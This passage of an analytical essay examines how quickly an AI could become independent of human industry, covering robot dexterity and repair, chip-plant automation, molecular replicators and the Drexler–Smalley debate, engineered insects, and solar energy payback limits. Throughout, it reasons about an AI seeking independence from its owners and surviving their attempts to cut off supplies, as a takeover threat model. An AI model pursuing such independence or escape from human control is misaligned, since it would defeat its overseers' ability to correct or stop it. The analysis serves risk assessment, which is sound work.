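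Elon Musk gave Lee's side some support in 2025, when he said that the hand and forearm accounted for most of the engineering difficulty of Optimus. But human-like hands may not be necessary. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Engineers can also bolt tools to a robot's arm so that it doesn't need to hold them. Lee accepts that reliable, cheap robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines around them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

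Cotra seems to have the better case on this point. Redesigning every machine in a chip's supply chain would take years, but an industry that doubles every year or two replaces most of its machines anyway.

#### Repair

Lee's second doubt is whether robots are durable enough. If a motor in the elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will find it worth using. A human body can work for decades and heal small injuries such as a cut finger.

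Short working lives reduce a robot population less when production is growing quickly, because more of the robots are new. If production doubles every year, half of all the robots ever built are less than a year old, so half would still be working even if each lasted only a year. If each lasted only a week, about 1.3 per cent would still be working, or 1.3 million out of 100 million built.

To be independent of people, robots must do more work between failures than their repairs take. Suppose a robot runs for 40 hours before it fails and another robot needs 10 hours to fix it. A quarter of the robots' work then goes into repairs, which is a lot but sustainable if they also have the parts. If the repair took more than 40 hours, the robots could not keep themselves running, and people would have to make up the difference. No company has shown that its humanoids can repair one another, so this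 may be Lee's strongest point.

Robots would also have to repair everything else. ASML's newest lithography machines were available for work only 84 per cent of the time in September 2026, according to IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026), with 90 per cent expected by the end of the year. Availability would presumably fall quickly without the technicians who service the machines.

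#### Tacit knowledge

Lee imagined that every employee of the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings particular machines need and have never written them down. Such practical know-how is called tacit knowledge.

The United States accidentally ran a small version of this experiment in the 2000s, when its nuclear weapons laboratories needed to make more of a secret material codenamed Fogbank. The old plant had closed, many of the experts had left and the records were poor. After years of work and tens of millions of dollars, the new product still did not behave properly. The laboratories eventually found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, and that a modern cleaning step was removing it. The original workers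 had not known about the impurity, so even perfect notes would have left it out.

Reports in 2024, however, put early yields at TSMC's Arizona plant slightly above those of comparable plants in Taiwan. Knowledge can evidently be transferred overseas within a few years if the people who have it go along and help. The transfer would be much harder in Lee's thought experiment, where nobody is left to ask.

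Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on what the Taiwanese workers do, because automating that work is profitable. Companies have at least begun this kind of work, since the Samsung engineer's job is to develop and deploy AI models for a chip plant. Cotra also replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error, but it would have to wait for each trial to finish. Lee's estimate of decades is probably too long for an AI that had watched the plants run for several years, though it may not be if the AI had only read about them.

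#### The incentive to automate

Lee asked why replacing the people in a chip plant would be hugely profitable if it did not make the plant run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough for the demand she expects.

The Samsung engineer's account supports Lee's view more than Cotra's here. Advanced chip plants are already fully automated except for maintenance and repair, and replacing the technicians with perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1 per cent. A robot that confused two similar seals and fitted the wrong one could cause enormous losses. The engineer also cites a forecast that 39 per cent of technician jobs in American chip factories may be vacant by 2030. But some entry-level training takes only 8 to 10 weeks, so a company short of technicians would do better to train people than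 to wait for robots.

Companies seeking ordinary profit could therefore take automation to 95 or 99 per cent and stop there, as Lee expects. He thinks specialised robots will work alongside people who carry parts, unload trucks and fix breakdowns. Collier raised a similar problem further up the supply chain, where there is little reward for automating the production of thousands of obscure components one at a time. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would learn all these jobs together, as language models learned to write essays, code and hold conversations. *The industrial explosion* notes that companies have far less data on how people do physical work and have to pay to collect more, which is a reason to expect robots to take longer to learn it.

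An AI that wanted independence for its own safety might still pay to automate the last 1 per cent, but it would have to justify the expense to its owners.

#### How the forecasts stand at the end of 2026

Lee said that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids, even if they were not amazing, would be a sign that he was wrong. Cotra had put current production at perhaps 10,000 a year, and even the lowest count for the first half of 2026 is almost twice that annual figure. Lee should therefore have moved some way towards Cotra's view by his own test.

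He also asked for lower costs and easier repair, but there is little evidence on repair. Cotra wanted a detailed map of which steps in the AI supply chain people still do, which a rising robot count does not provide. A probability of less than 10 per cent within twenty years now looks too low, because AI systems may help to design better robots. For the outcome to be more likely than not within ten years, almost everything would have to go well, including the automation of dull parts of the supply chain that are not a priority for anyone.

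### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would probably think both forecasts are too fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and adopting them. Even if invention speeds up enormously, people and organisations can adopt AI only as fast as they change how they work. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can kill people.

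Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. Since nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he thinks a few extra years matter little. He also thinks the arrival of AI workers would be more like an influx of skilled labourers than the spread of the car, because a company can give a new employee a task without redesigning itself.

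A forty-year delay would matter, but the factories in the electricity example had to change because the motor could do only one thing. A robot able to do a worker's job could start in the existing building. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for the years before such robots exist, when each new machine can do only part of a job and managers have to rearrange the rest. An AI would also still need people during those years. The argument would be much weaker after a takeover, because an AI that ran its own factories would not have to persuade their managers.

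### Which delays independence would remove

The delays have six main causes, and the four degrees of independence would remove them unevenly.

| Cause of delay | Where it slows production today | Degree that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Installing equipment in Arizona; raising yield in a new chip process | First (no human expertise), apart from what only experiments can reveal |
| Labour | Winding transformer coils; repairing chipmaking machines | Second (no human labour) |
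| Demand | Transformer makers afraid of a slump; mines waiting for higher prices | Second, if the agent also controls the plants |
| Permits | Mines and chip plants in the United States | None |
| Equipment | Too few EUV machines; too few transformer factories | Fourth (no factories); the third (no distant suppliers) removes only the shipping |
| Process time | Hardening concrete; wafers that spend months in the plant; test runs | None, though the fourth would replace these processes with others |

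Independence from human expertise would help sooner than other kinds of independence, because it doesn't require robots. An AI that knew every job could train technicians and direct inexperienced crews. With such an AI, building in Arizona might have taken little longer than in Taiwan. Whether an AI needs permits depends on how much power it has. Even an entirely independent AI could need a government's permission to dig, and an AI that depended on millions of workers could be powerful enough to dig without permission.

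Doing without distant suppliers might slow an AI down at first. ASML can concentrate on lithography because thousands of other companies make its parts. A single site that made everything it needed would have to do all of those companies' work itself, much of it probably at too small a scale to be efficient.

An AI with robots for every job, no permits to wait for and a proven chip process to copy might build a new chip plant in a year or a little longer, compared with about two years in Taiwan. It could pour the foundations and assemble the lithography machines at the same time, but assembling the machines would still take seven to nine months, and producing the first wafers would take several more. To expand much faster, the AI would need a way to make computers without lithography machines or chip plants.

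## Machines that would build from sunlight, air and soil

Algae in ponds copy themselves from untreated matter, which no factory does. The simplest algae are single cells, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide in the smallest species. Pigments in the cell absorb light, and the cell uses the energy to split water and build sugars from carbon dioxide. It turns the sugars into fats and the units of DNA, and adds some nitrogen to make amino acids, the building blocks of protein. It also absorbs dissolved phosphorus, sulphur, magnesium and iron, and traces of a few other metals. When it has grown enough and copied its DNA, it divides.

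In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say many strains double in ten to twenty hours. One recently developed strain doubles in just over two hours.

Even algae do not always reach full closure. About half of the species that biologists have tested need vitamin B12 but cannot make it, so they have to get this "vitamin part", in the NASA planners' phrase, from bacteria.

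### What a ribosome can build

Every living cell makes its proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes. A strand of messenger RNA, which carries instructions from the DNA, passes through the ribosome, and each group of three letters on the strand determines which amino acid is added next. The finished chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Different strands produce different proteins, so the same kind of machine can make the proteins of a fruit fly or a porcupine. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the ribosome to a universal 3D printer, though it is universal only for the building blocks of life.

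Ribosomes make only protein. But some proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular chemical reactions, and cells use enzymes to make many other materials, including wood, bone and the glassy shells of algae called diatoms. No known organism makes steel, aluminium metal or crystals of pure silicon.

Ribosomes also limit how fast a bacterium can grow, because they have to make the protein for new ribosomes. One bacterial ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids. At 20 amino acids a second, another ribosome needs about six minutes to assemble that many. If ribosomes did nothing else, their number could double every six minutes, but they also have to make all the other proteins in the cell. If a third of their work goes into new ribosomes, the doubling time is about 19 minutes. The gut bacterium *E. coli* doubles in about 20 minutes in a rich broth that contains ready-made amino acids, whereas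 an alga has to make its own.

### Why small things copy themselves quickly

Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of them real and some only proposed. Their trend line is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. It gives 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kg, nearly seven months for an organism of 1 kg, and ten years for anything that weighs 100 tons. NASA's lunar factory would have beaten the line by a factor of ten, but its replication time of one year was only a trial value.

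The usual explanation for animals is that a bigger body has to distribute food and oxygen through a longer network of branching vessels. The explanation for machines is simpler. Suppose two robot arms move at the same speed and one is a tenth as long as the other. The short arm finishes each movement in a tenth of the time. It handles parts with a thousandth of the mass, but a thousand short arms fit into the space of the large one, and together they process ten times as much material. If the parts of a machine shrink in length by a factor of a million, its output per kilogram should rise by the same factor.

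Small things can still double quickly in large quantities. A kilogram of bacteria doubles as fast as a single bacterium while the food lasts, whereas a one-kilogram animal takes months.

Besides size, complexity and disordered raw material also make copying slower. One Lego robot copied itself far faster than the trend line predicts because it only had to put together a few ready-made parts. Freitas and Merkle's own design for a molecular assembler would copy itself at least a thousand times more slowly than a living thing of the same size. They suspect that small machines could eventually outpace biology, but write that nobody has worked out the scaling laws for artificial replicators. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* argues that fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, prove that physical things can double very fast but are weak evidence on their own about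 what AI could do.

### Placing molecules one at a time

Chemists usually control the ingredients, temperature and pressure of a reaction, but the molecules collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, the central step of molecular manufacturing, a machine would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where it would form a bond. Drexler set out the physics of such machines in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis.

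He imagined something like a tiny factory robot. In a popular account that Freitas and Merkle quote, each arm would carry a tool loaded with a few atoms, transfer them to the workpiece and swap the spent tool for a fresh one. It would do this about a million times a second and make a mistake about once in a trillion steps.

Such accuracy would require very stiff arms, because at room temperature everything on this scale vibrates. The typical displacement of an arm's tip is

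σ = √(kT / s)

where s is the arm's stiffness and kT, the typical energy of thermal motion, is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tip wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, which is small compared with the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm that was a hundred times floppier would wander by 0.2 nanometres and often hit the wrong atom. This is why Drexler and his followers prefer diamond and similar rigid carbon structures to protein. Freitas and Merkle add that such materials are chemically inert and durable.

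A single machine that places molecules one at a time would take far too long to make anything visible. The proposed solution is convergent assembly, in which many tiny machines make tiny blocks, somewhat larger machines join those blocks into bigger ones, and so on. In one version that Freitas and Merkle describe, each stage joins eight blocks into one that is twice as wide. Going from a one-nanometre block to a one-metre product then takes log₂(10⁹), or about 30, stages. The early stages require an enormous number of joins, but a huge number of fast machines make them in parallel.

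Drexler's 1992 design is for a ten-stage machine that weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of product an hour. If it could make every kind of part it contains, it could copy itself in about an hour. It starts from a solution of small organic molecules, which somebody has to prepare and deliver.

### The argument for hourly doubling on sunlight and air

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in their supplement. They argue that a superintelligence could probably build microscopic machines that live off their surroundings as algae do, but are made of much stronger materials. Their argument has roughly six steps:

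1. Tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight already exist, because algae do it.
2. Evolution has not come close to the limits of what physics allows.
3. Protein is a weak material, and mechanosynthesis could produce machines with much stronger bonds.
4. Ribosomes offer a way to begin. Specially designed proteins could serve as the first tools, and those tools could make better ones.
5. The new machines could get carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air and power from sunlight, and could double every hour.
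6. Designing them is mainly a problem of thinking, so a superintelligence could probably do it.

The first step is certainly true, and the supplement gives good reasons for the second. Evolution can only keep changes that help immediately, and it spreads them slowly. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage takes about 2 ln(N) / 0.03 generations to spread through a population of N, or about 768 generations for a population of 100,000. Changes that are useless unless they occur together hardly spread at all. If a structure needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. Yudkowsky and Soares count only three times that life has evolved a freely rotating wheel, all at the molecular scale.

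But a design can outperform living things in one respect without being better at copying itself. A cargo plane carries ten thousand times as much as any bird and flies far faster. Yet a pair of sparrows can raise several young in a summer on insects and seeds, while building another plane takes an aluminium smelter, an engine factory and thousands of suppliers. Transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than nerve cells, but making them requires one of the longest supply chains in the world. People have outdone biology many times at strength and speed, but never at reproducing from materials found nearby. The second and third steps therefore support the fifth much less than they seem to.

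The one-hour doubling time in the fifth step seems to come from *Nanosystems*. According to Freitas and Merkle, that figure is for the book's desktop system, which takes in prepared molecules. A machine that gathered its own materials and energy would have to collect carbon from very dilute carbon dioxide, break strong chemical bonds and power this work with sunlight, so it would have more work to do for each copy and more equipment to reproduce. Drexler also considered a small self-contained replicator with a single arm. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would perform about 200 operations a second and take about a day to build something as complicated as itself.

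Air alone might not be enough either. Freitas and Merkle worked on an assembler that would be made almost entirely of carbon and hydrogen, but it would still need a few atoms of silicon and tin to make the tools for each copy. A machine on the ground could probably find traces of both in soil, but one floating in the air would have trouble finding them.

None of this rules out the machines. An alga also collects dilute carbon dioxide and makes all its own equipment, and it does so within a day. For a machine with no suppliers, a doubling time of hours or days therefore looks more defensible than one hour, unless the machine turned out to be much better than algae at every part of the job. The difference would hardly matter to an AI seeking independence, because at one doubling a day, a gram becomes a thousand tonnes in 30 days if nothing limits its growth.

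Yudkowsky and Soares present the last step as their best guess, and accept that an early superintelligence might be unable to build a machine that is possible in principle.

### Smalley and Drexler

The best-known attack on molecular manufacturing came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between Drexler and Smalley.

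Smalley argued in 2001 that a molecular assembler would need fingers to hold every atom in a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them. An assembler would position whole molecules, and bonds between neighbouring atoms would hold each molecule together.

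Smalley wrote that if the assembler worked like an enzyme, it would need water and could not make anything that is unstable in water. That would exclude silicon, steel, copper and most of the other materials used in modern technology. If it worked without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that chemists had not found in centuries.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a chosen place and orientation, and keep them away from anything they should not react with. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water, and argued that control over the position of molecules would expand what they can do.

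In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange and a simple arm can push in only a few directions. Drexler had suggested that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, the designer could try other conditions or another product. Smalley replied that he had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

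Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, and Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis requires water was too strong. Some enzymes keep working in organic solvents that contain almost no water. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a June 2004 letter in which Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim about water.

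Smalley's point about the short list is harder to dismiss. A self-copying factory needs a reliable reaction for every kind of structure in it, including the tools that carry out the reactions. That could take fewer than a hundred reactions or more than a thousand. General physical principles cannot settle the number, and neither man had the experimental evidence to do so.

The physicist Richard Jones, another critic of Drexler, took a more moderate position in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He found no obvious errors in Drexler's book *Nanosystems* and nothing in the proposals that plainly breaks a physical law, but he saw real difficulties, partly because Drexler had to rely on estimates where good data did not yet exist. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed the subject in 2015 and found little consensus on whether such manufacturing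 was feasible.

### Conditions inside a very small machine

Smalley and Drexler mostly argued about molecular machines in general. A machine that had to work outdoors would face further problems, and some critics think a design that overcame them all would end up resembling a bacterium.

A machine made largely of an uncommon element could not spread far beyond the places where that element is easy to find. Iron is common in rock, but parts of the ocean have so little dissolved iron that it limits the growth of algae, which need very little of it. Metal parts would also corrode. Losing a thousandth of a millimetre to rust would destroy a machine of that size, though it would not harm a steel beam.

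*Air and water.* The tools that add carbon to diamond have to be extremely reactive. Water or oxygen would ruin them, so they need a very good vacuum. A desktop factory could have one large vacuum chamber with heavy pumps, while a microscopic machine would have to maintain its own vacuum and still let raw material in. Critics expect it to leak, or to use too much energy on pumping. Freitas and Merkle's design would bind each incoming molecule before passing it inside, which might help, but nobody has shown that it would work.

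*Sticking and friction.* The attraction between surfaces becomes more important as objects shrink. In a cell, water keeps the parts from clumping together, but parts without a liquid around them might stick. Drexler argued that perfectly smooth diamond surfaces would slide over each other with very little friction, but critics say some of the best real candidates, such as nested carbon tubes, appear to have far more friction than he estimated.

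*Flexibility.* An enzyme changes shape as it binds a molecule, and uses these changes to drive one reaction with the energy of another. A rigid tool cannot do this, and a flexible one shakes too much at room temperature for an arm to place it accurately. If a machine needs flexible enzymes to process its raw materials, it also needs ribosomes to make the enzymes and water for them to work in. Such a machine already contains most of a cell, and adding rigid arms would take a lot of extra resources.

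Defenders reply that these objections consider each problem separately and assume the least convenient solution to each. A designer, unlike evolution, can change several things at once. For example, a machine could receive power mechanically or electrically through a sealed wall, and then it would not need enzymes to carry energy around inside.

The defenders are right that listing difficulties does not prove that such machines are impossible. But the solutions must all work together and fit inside a machine that can also build them. The critics' case is therefore stronger against a dust-sized machine that has to provide its own vacuum, power and clean ingredients than against a nanofactory in a laboratory, where people or other machines can supply them.

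A compromise would use both kinds of machine. Engineered cells could copy themselves and gather the raw materials, and dry machines in a protected place could make the few products that cells cannot. This would avoid most of the objections about outdoor conditions, but the AI would in effect be running a small factory supplied by a farm instead of a single machine that does everything.

### Would bacteria have got there first?

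If a much faster way of living on sunlight and air is possible, it seems odd that no microbe has found it in more than three billion years. Microbes have enormous populations and short generations, and even a slight gain in speed helps them. So evolution has probably come closer to the limit on copying speed than to the limit on, say, the strength of bone.

The usual answer is that evolution improves what it already has, so it may have found nearly the fastest way to grow a cell out of protein without ever producing anything close to a machine made of something else. Mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, give this some support. They appear never to have evolved, yet scientists have warned that they could be a grave biological hazard because natural defences might fail to recognise them.

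Mirror bacteria would have no new ability to manufacture anything, though, and there is no obvious reason they would grow faster than ordinary ones. The argument from evolution makes it unlikely that a modestly redesigned cell would copy itself much faster than cells do now, but it doesn't show that faster copying is impossible.

### How much stronger than flesh?

Yudkowsky often explains the difference between cells and designed machines by saying that "static cling" holds proteins together. A critic objected that this is misleading, because covalent bonds, the kind found in diamond, join the atoms along a protein chain. Yudkowsky replied in December 2023, in a discussion titled *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, that a structure fails at its weakest link, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape. The folded parts of a protein are held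 together mainly by weak forces, which give way before the covalent bonds do.

He conceded that bone does not fit this account. The bonds in its mineral are about as strong as those in diamond, and he thought bone was weaker mostly because it is irregular and full of fault lines.

Others in the discussion distinguished strength from toughness, the ability to resist cracking. Diamond is strong but brittle. One commenter put the toughness of ordinary diamond at about 2 in the usual units and that of bone at 2 to 4, rising to as much as 20 as a crack spreads and changes direction. Some artificial diamond reaches more than 26. Another commenter, a physicist, thought that the best carbon composites would outperform the strongest biological materials by less than a factor of ten, a much smaller gap than the difference in strength between a covalent bond and the weak forces in a folded protein.

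Yudkowsky is right that a machine could be much stronger than flesh, though he exaggerates how flimsy living things are, as his critics say. The dispute has little bearing on supply chains. Stronger bonds would help a machine survive heat and hold its tools still, but the time it takes to copy itself depends on how quickly it can gather material and energy and assemble the parts. Strong bonds can even slow copying, since the machine has to break the bonds in its raw material before using it.

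### Factories that cannot live outdoors

Drexler came to think that free-living replicators were unnecessary. His 1986 book had warned that tough artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and destroy the natural world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". He later wrote that the ideas behind those passages were thoroughly obsolete within a few years.

Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes a 2004 paper in which Chris Phoenix and Drexler describe the alternative, nanofactories that could be highly productive without being able to move about, use natural resources or evolve. They could make more nanofactories, as machine tools make more machine tools, but none of their small parts would work outside the factory. Phoenix and Drexler thought that building a free-living replicator would be possible but very difficult, and that there would be little incentive to do it.

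Freitas also quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which listed five abilities that such a replicator would have to fit into one small package. It would need to move through its environment, protect itself with a shell, carry a full set of instructions and the computers to use them, break down whatever it found into simple ingredients, and build with those ingredients. A nanofactory needs only the instructions and the ability to build. The center concluded that nobody could create grey goo by accident, but that the laws of physics did not appear to rule out creating it on purpose. Freitas concluded from this that governments should ban free-living replicators and regulate the safer systems, because a total ban would fail and hold back work on defences.

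The point about incentives is convincing for a company, because a manufacturer with customers and a gas supply gains nothing from a product that can consume leaves. It is much less convincing for an AI that expects people to cut off its supplies, since that AI would value the abilities a company would leave out.

Even so, the AI might not need to put them all into one speck, because it could connect a nanofactory to solar panels and a small chemical plant that made feedstock from air and water. This installation would have the third degree of independence, freedom from distant suppliers, and would avoid most of the problems of operating outdoors. But it would stay in one place, where an enemy could find it.

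### Large engineered organisms

An AI might also get much of what it wanted from biology. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that an AI has several ways to replace human industry and does not depend on diamond machines. If those machines are impossible, it could design a species whose members build power stations and chip factories by instinct, as termites build mounds. A gram of DNA can store about 215 million gigabytes, which is plenty of room for the plans. If the species failed too, the AI could use robot factories that copy themselves.

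The wide range of estimates for robot factories shows how uncertain all this is. The essay cites a claimed doubling time of about five weeks. A commenter guessed that an ordinary machine shop would take about five years to reproduce its own equipment, not counting the electronics and other parts it could not make.

Another commenter proposed a more specific role for animals. Insects can double their total mass every one to three days on cheap food. An AI could design insects that bred this fast and then rearranged their bodies into large working animals, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. AI systems running on ordinary computers would control the animals remotely, so the animals would not need to think. The animals could build conventional mines, factories and power stations.

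A fruit fly population can grow quickly because a generation takes about ten days in warm conditions and a female can lay several hundred eggs. If the population grows a hundredfold in each generation, it doubles 6.6 times in ten days, or once every day and a half.

Even at the slightly slower pace of one doubling every two days, one gram would become 10¹² kg after about 50 doublings, or 100 days, if food and control were unlimited. That is about the mass of all the people and cattle on Earth, and enough for 10 billion bodies of 100 kg each.

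Food would limit the insects' growth, but only near the end. Animals are roughly 70 per cent water, so 10¹² kg of insects contains about 300 million tonnes of dry matter. If they turned a quarter of their dry food into body mass, they would have to eat 1.2 billion tonnes, about 40 per cent of the world's yearly grain harvest, and they would need half of it in the last two days. Farm waste could replace some of the grain, but somebody would have to collect it from fields all over the world and make it digestible. The insects could reach a million tonnes, or 10 million large bodies, in 80 days on about a thousandth as much food.

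The more serious objection, which commenters on the essay attribute to Tom Davidson, is that the proposal requires much more than any known organism does. Fruit flies breed quickly, and larger animals can do complicated work, but no animal does both. On Freitas and Merkle's trend line, a 100 kg body would take nearly two years to reproduce. The proposal gets around this by having millions of small animals merge into a large one. Metamorphosis is no precedent for that, because a caterpillar only rebuilds its own body. The nearest natural example may be the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, in which as many as 100,000 cells gather into a single moving slug. The slug is a few millimetres long and does little except find a good place to release spores. Merging bodies would also have to get rid of a great deal of heat.

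The alternative is to leave the insects small and have them do the work. But real flies learn very little that would be useful to an AI, and they cannot follow instructions. One commenter suggested giving each artificial fly an antenna so that a central AI could direct it by microwave.

In a 2025 *PNAS* paper on “fly microbots”, Sasha Rayshubskiy's team at the Rowland Institute at Harvard reported altering the genes of fruit flies and using patterns of light or smells to make them walk along chosen routes. Swarms traced words on the floor, and flies hauled objects that weighed nearly as much as they did. The team relied on reflexes that flies already have, such as walking towards a signal. Fitting a pipe is a much more complex task, and flies have no reflex for it.

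Controlling the bodies remotely would also require a lot of computing. On Binder's central figures, one server can direct about 130 of them, so 10 billion would need about 77 million servers. The AI could breed that many bodies in three months but lack the servers to direct most of them.

Still, the proposal avoids several of the objections to diamond machines. It relies on enzymes, water and abundant elements, and cows are proof that such a body can work. Whether anyone could design the animals depends largely on how well a computer could predict how a creature that has never existed would grow.

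### What the AI would run on

An AI also needs computing hardware, which neither algae nor engineered animals provide. In the discussion about bond strength, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could repurpose algae to build enough hardware to run on after people were dead. He did not explain how the algae would do this, and a commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* said that synthetic biology offers no really obvious way to build a GPU.

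The human brain shows that wet, protein-based matter can compute on about 20 watts. But a brain takes years to grow and learn, and nobody knows how to copy a trained AI into living tissue. Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because their behaviour was easy to calculate, but these would need the dry, precise machinery that is hardest to keep working outdoors.

So the fourth degree of independence requires two inventions: a replicator that can run on and build with unprocessed materials, and a way for it to make computers. With only the first, an AI could have a workforce that grew on sunlight and farm waste, but it would still need quartz mines, wafer plants and lithography machines for its own chips.

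## Limits set by energy, heat and scarce elements

A machine cannot copy itself faster than it can collect the energy to build the copy. This limit applies to microscopic replicators as well as chip plants, so it can show how fast an industry could grow even with technology that nobody has built. The limit depends on the energy payback time, which is how long an energy system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make from raw materials and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. An industry running on such panels could grow by at most a tenth per day, so it would need about a week to double even if nothing else slowed its growth.

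In Part 4 of his series on the industrial explosion, Damon Binder estimates how short this time could become. He assumes plentiful robot labour and decades of engineering progress, but leaves out molecular manufacturing.

### The least energy a material can cost

Most metals occur in the ground combined with oxygen or sulphur. Iron ore, for example, is mainly iron oxide, and a smelter has to remove the oxygen. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy this takes, called the Gibbs free energy of the reaction, and no machine can use less, however advanced it is. The minimum is about 6.6 MJ for a kilogram of iron and 29 MJ for a kilogram of aluminium. For most materials it is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

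The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy required, and decades of effort have barely improved on that. Saving more heat takes extra equipment, which also takes energy to build. A superintelligent metallurgist could therefore cut the energy needed to make these metals by at most about half.

Copper production has more room for improvement. Copper's main ores contain sulphur, which gives off so much energy when it oxidises that the theoretical minimum energy for producing the metal is below zero. But miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and producers use around 37 MJ per kilogram.

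Since the energy per kilogram cannot fall very far, the best way to shorten the payback time is to use fewer kilograms.

### A solar field that lasts one year

Binder starts from present technology. In his tables of the American economy, which assume that robots do all the work, solar power takes about 1.6 years to make up for all its inputs, including what its suppliers use up. Steel mills take less than three weeks and machine tool makers about a month. An economy that ran on today's solar panels therefore could not double in less than 13 months, however fast its other industries were. Fossil fuels make up for their inputs much sooner, but burning them on this scale would release enormous amounts of carbon dioxide long before they ran out.

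Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors. An industry that doubles every few weeks doesn't need panels that last that long, and Binder designs everything to last one year. His panel is a plastic film that weighs 100 grams per square metre. Robots would unroll it over the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystalline material. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and one captures visible light while the other captures the near-infrared light that passes through the first.

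A square metre of this film takes about 4.1 MJ to make. In a sunny place it would supply an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate that much energy in about 28 hours.

Transmission and storage take far more material and energy to build than the panels. Sending one kilowatt over 1,000 km takes about 3 kg of aluminium wire and 13 kg of steel towers, while the panels that produce that kilowatt weigh only about 2.5 kg. Batteries take a lot of energy to make because they store energy in chemical bonds, and forming the bonds in their materials takes a similar amount. Binder chooses batteries that store energy in iron, because iron ore is almost free. Even these take nearly four times as much energy to make as they can deliver on one charge. With batteries and 1,000 km of transmission, the system generates the energy used to build it in about ten days.

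### Counting the factories and the delays

That figure includes the energy that goes into the solar field but not the energy used to build the smelters and factories that make it. A slowly growing economy can spread the energy used to build a smelter over decades of output. If industry grows at a steady rate g, however, the average age of its equipment is only 1/g. At 5 per cent a day, the average smelter is 20 days old, so the energy used to build it has to count against 20 days of output.

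For the system with storage and 1,000 km of transmission, this leads to the equation

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

with g measured per day. The 10.4 is the direct payback time in days, and the term with 154 covers the factories. To get it, Binder went through 36 processes and estimated how long each plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. An aluminium cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build and turns out metal that embodies 62 million MJ a year, so it reaches that point after about 16 days. The solution is a growth rate of 5.4 per cent a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

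Builders also have to use energy before they get any back. Turning raw materials into a working field takes a little over two days on average, partly because a field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Most of the factories would take two or three weeks to build. These delays raise the doubling time from 13 days to 16.

| Design | Direct payback (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
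|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km of transmission, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km of transmission, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

The figures in the table are for factories that all stand close together. If materials were delayed by up to twelve days at every step of the supply chain, the doubling time would still be between about ten days and a month for all four designs.

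These are lower limits on the doubling time of power supply, and the rest of the economy could take longer to double. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

### Parts that nobody has tested

Nobody has built this system, and several parts of it go beyond what engineers have shown to work:

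- *The solar film.* Cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28 per cent efficiency in the laboratory, but companies do not yet make them on a large scale. Binder assumes about 25 per cent for a finished panel, which would have to survive a year outdoors under a thin plastic cover.
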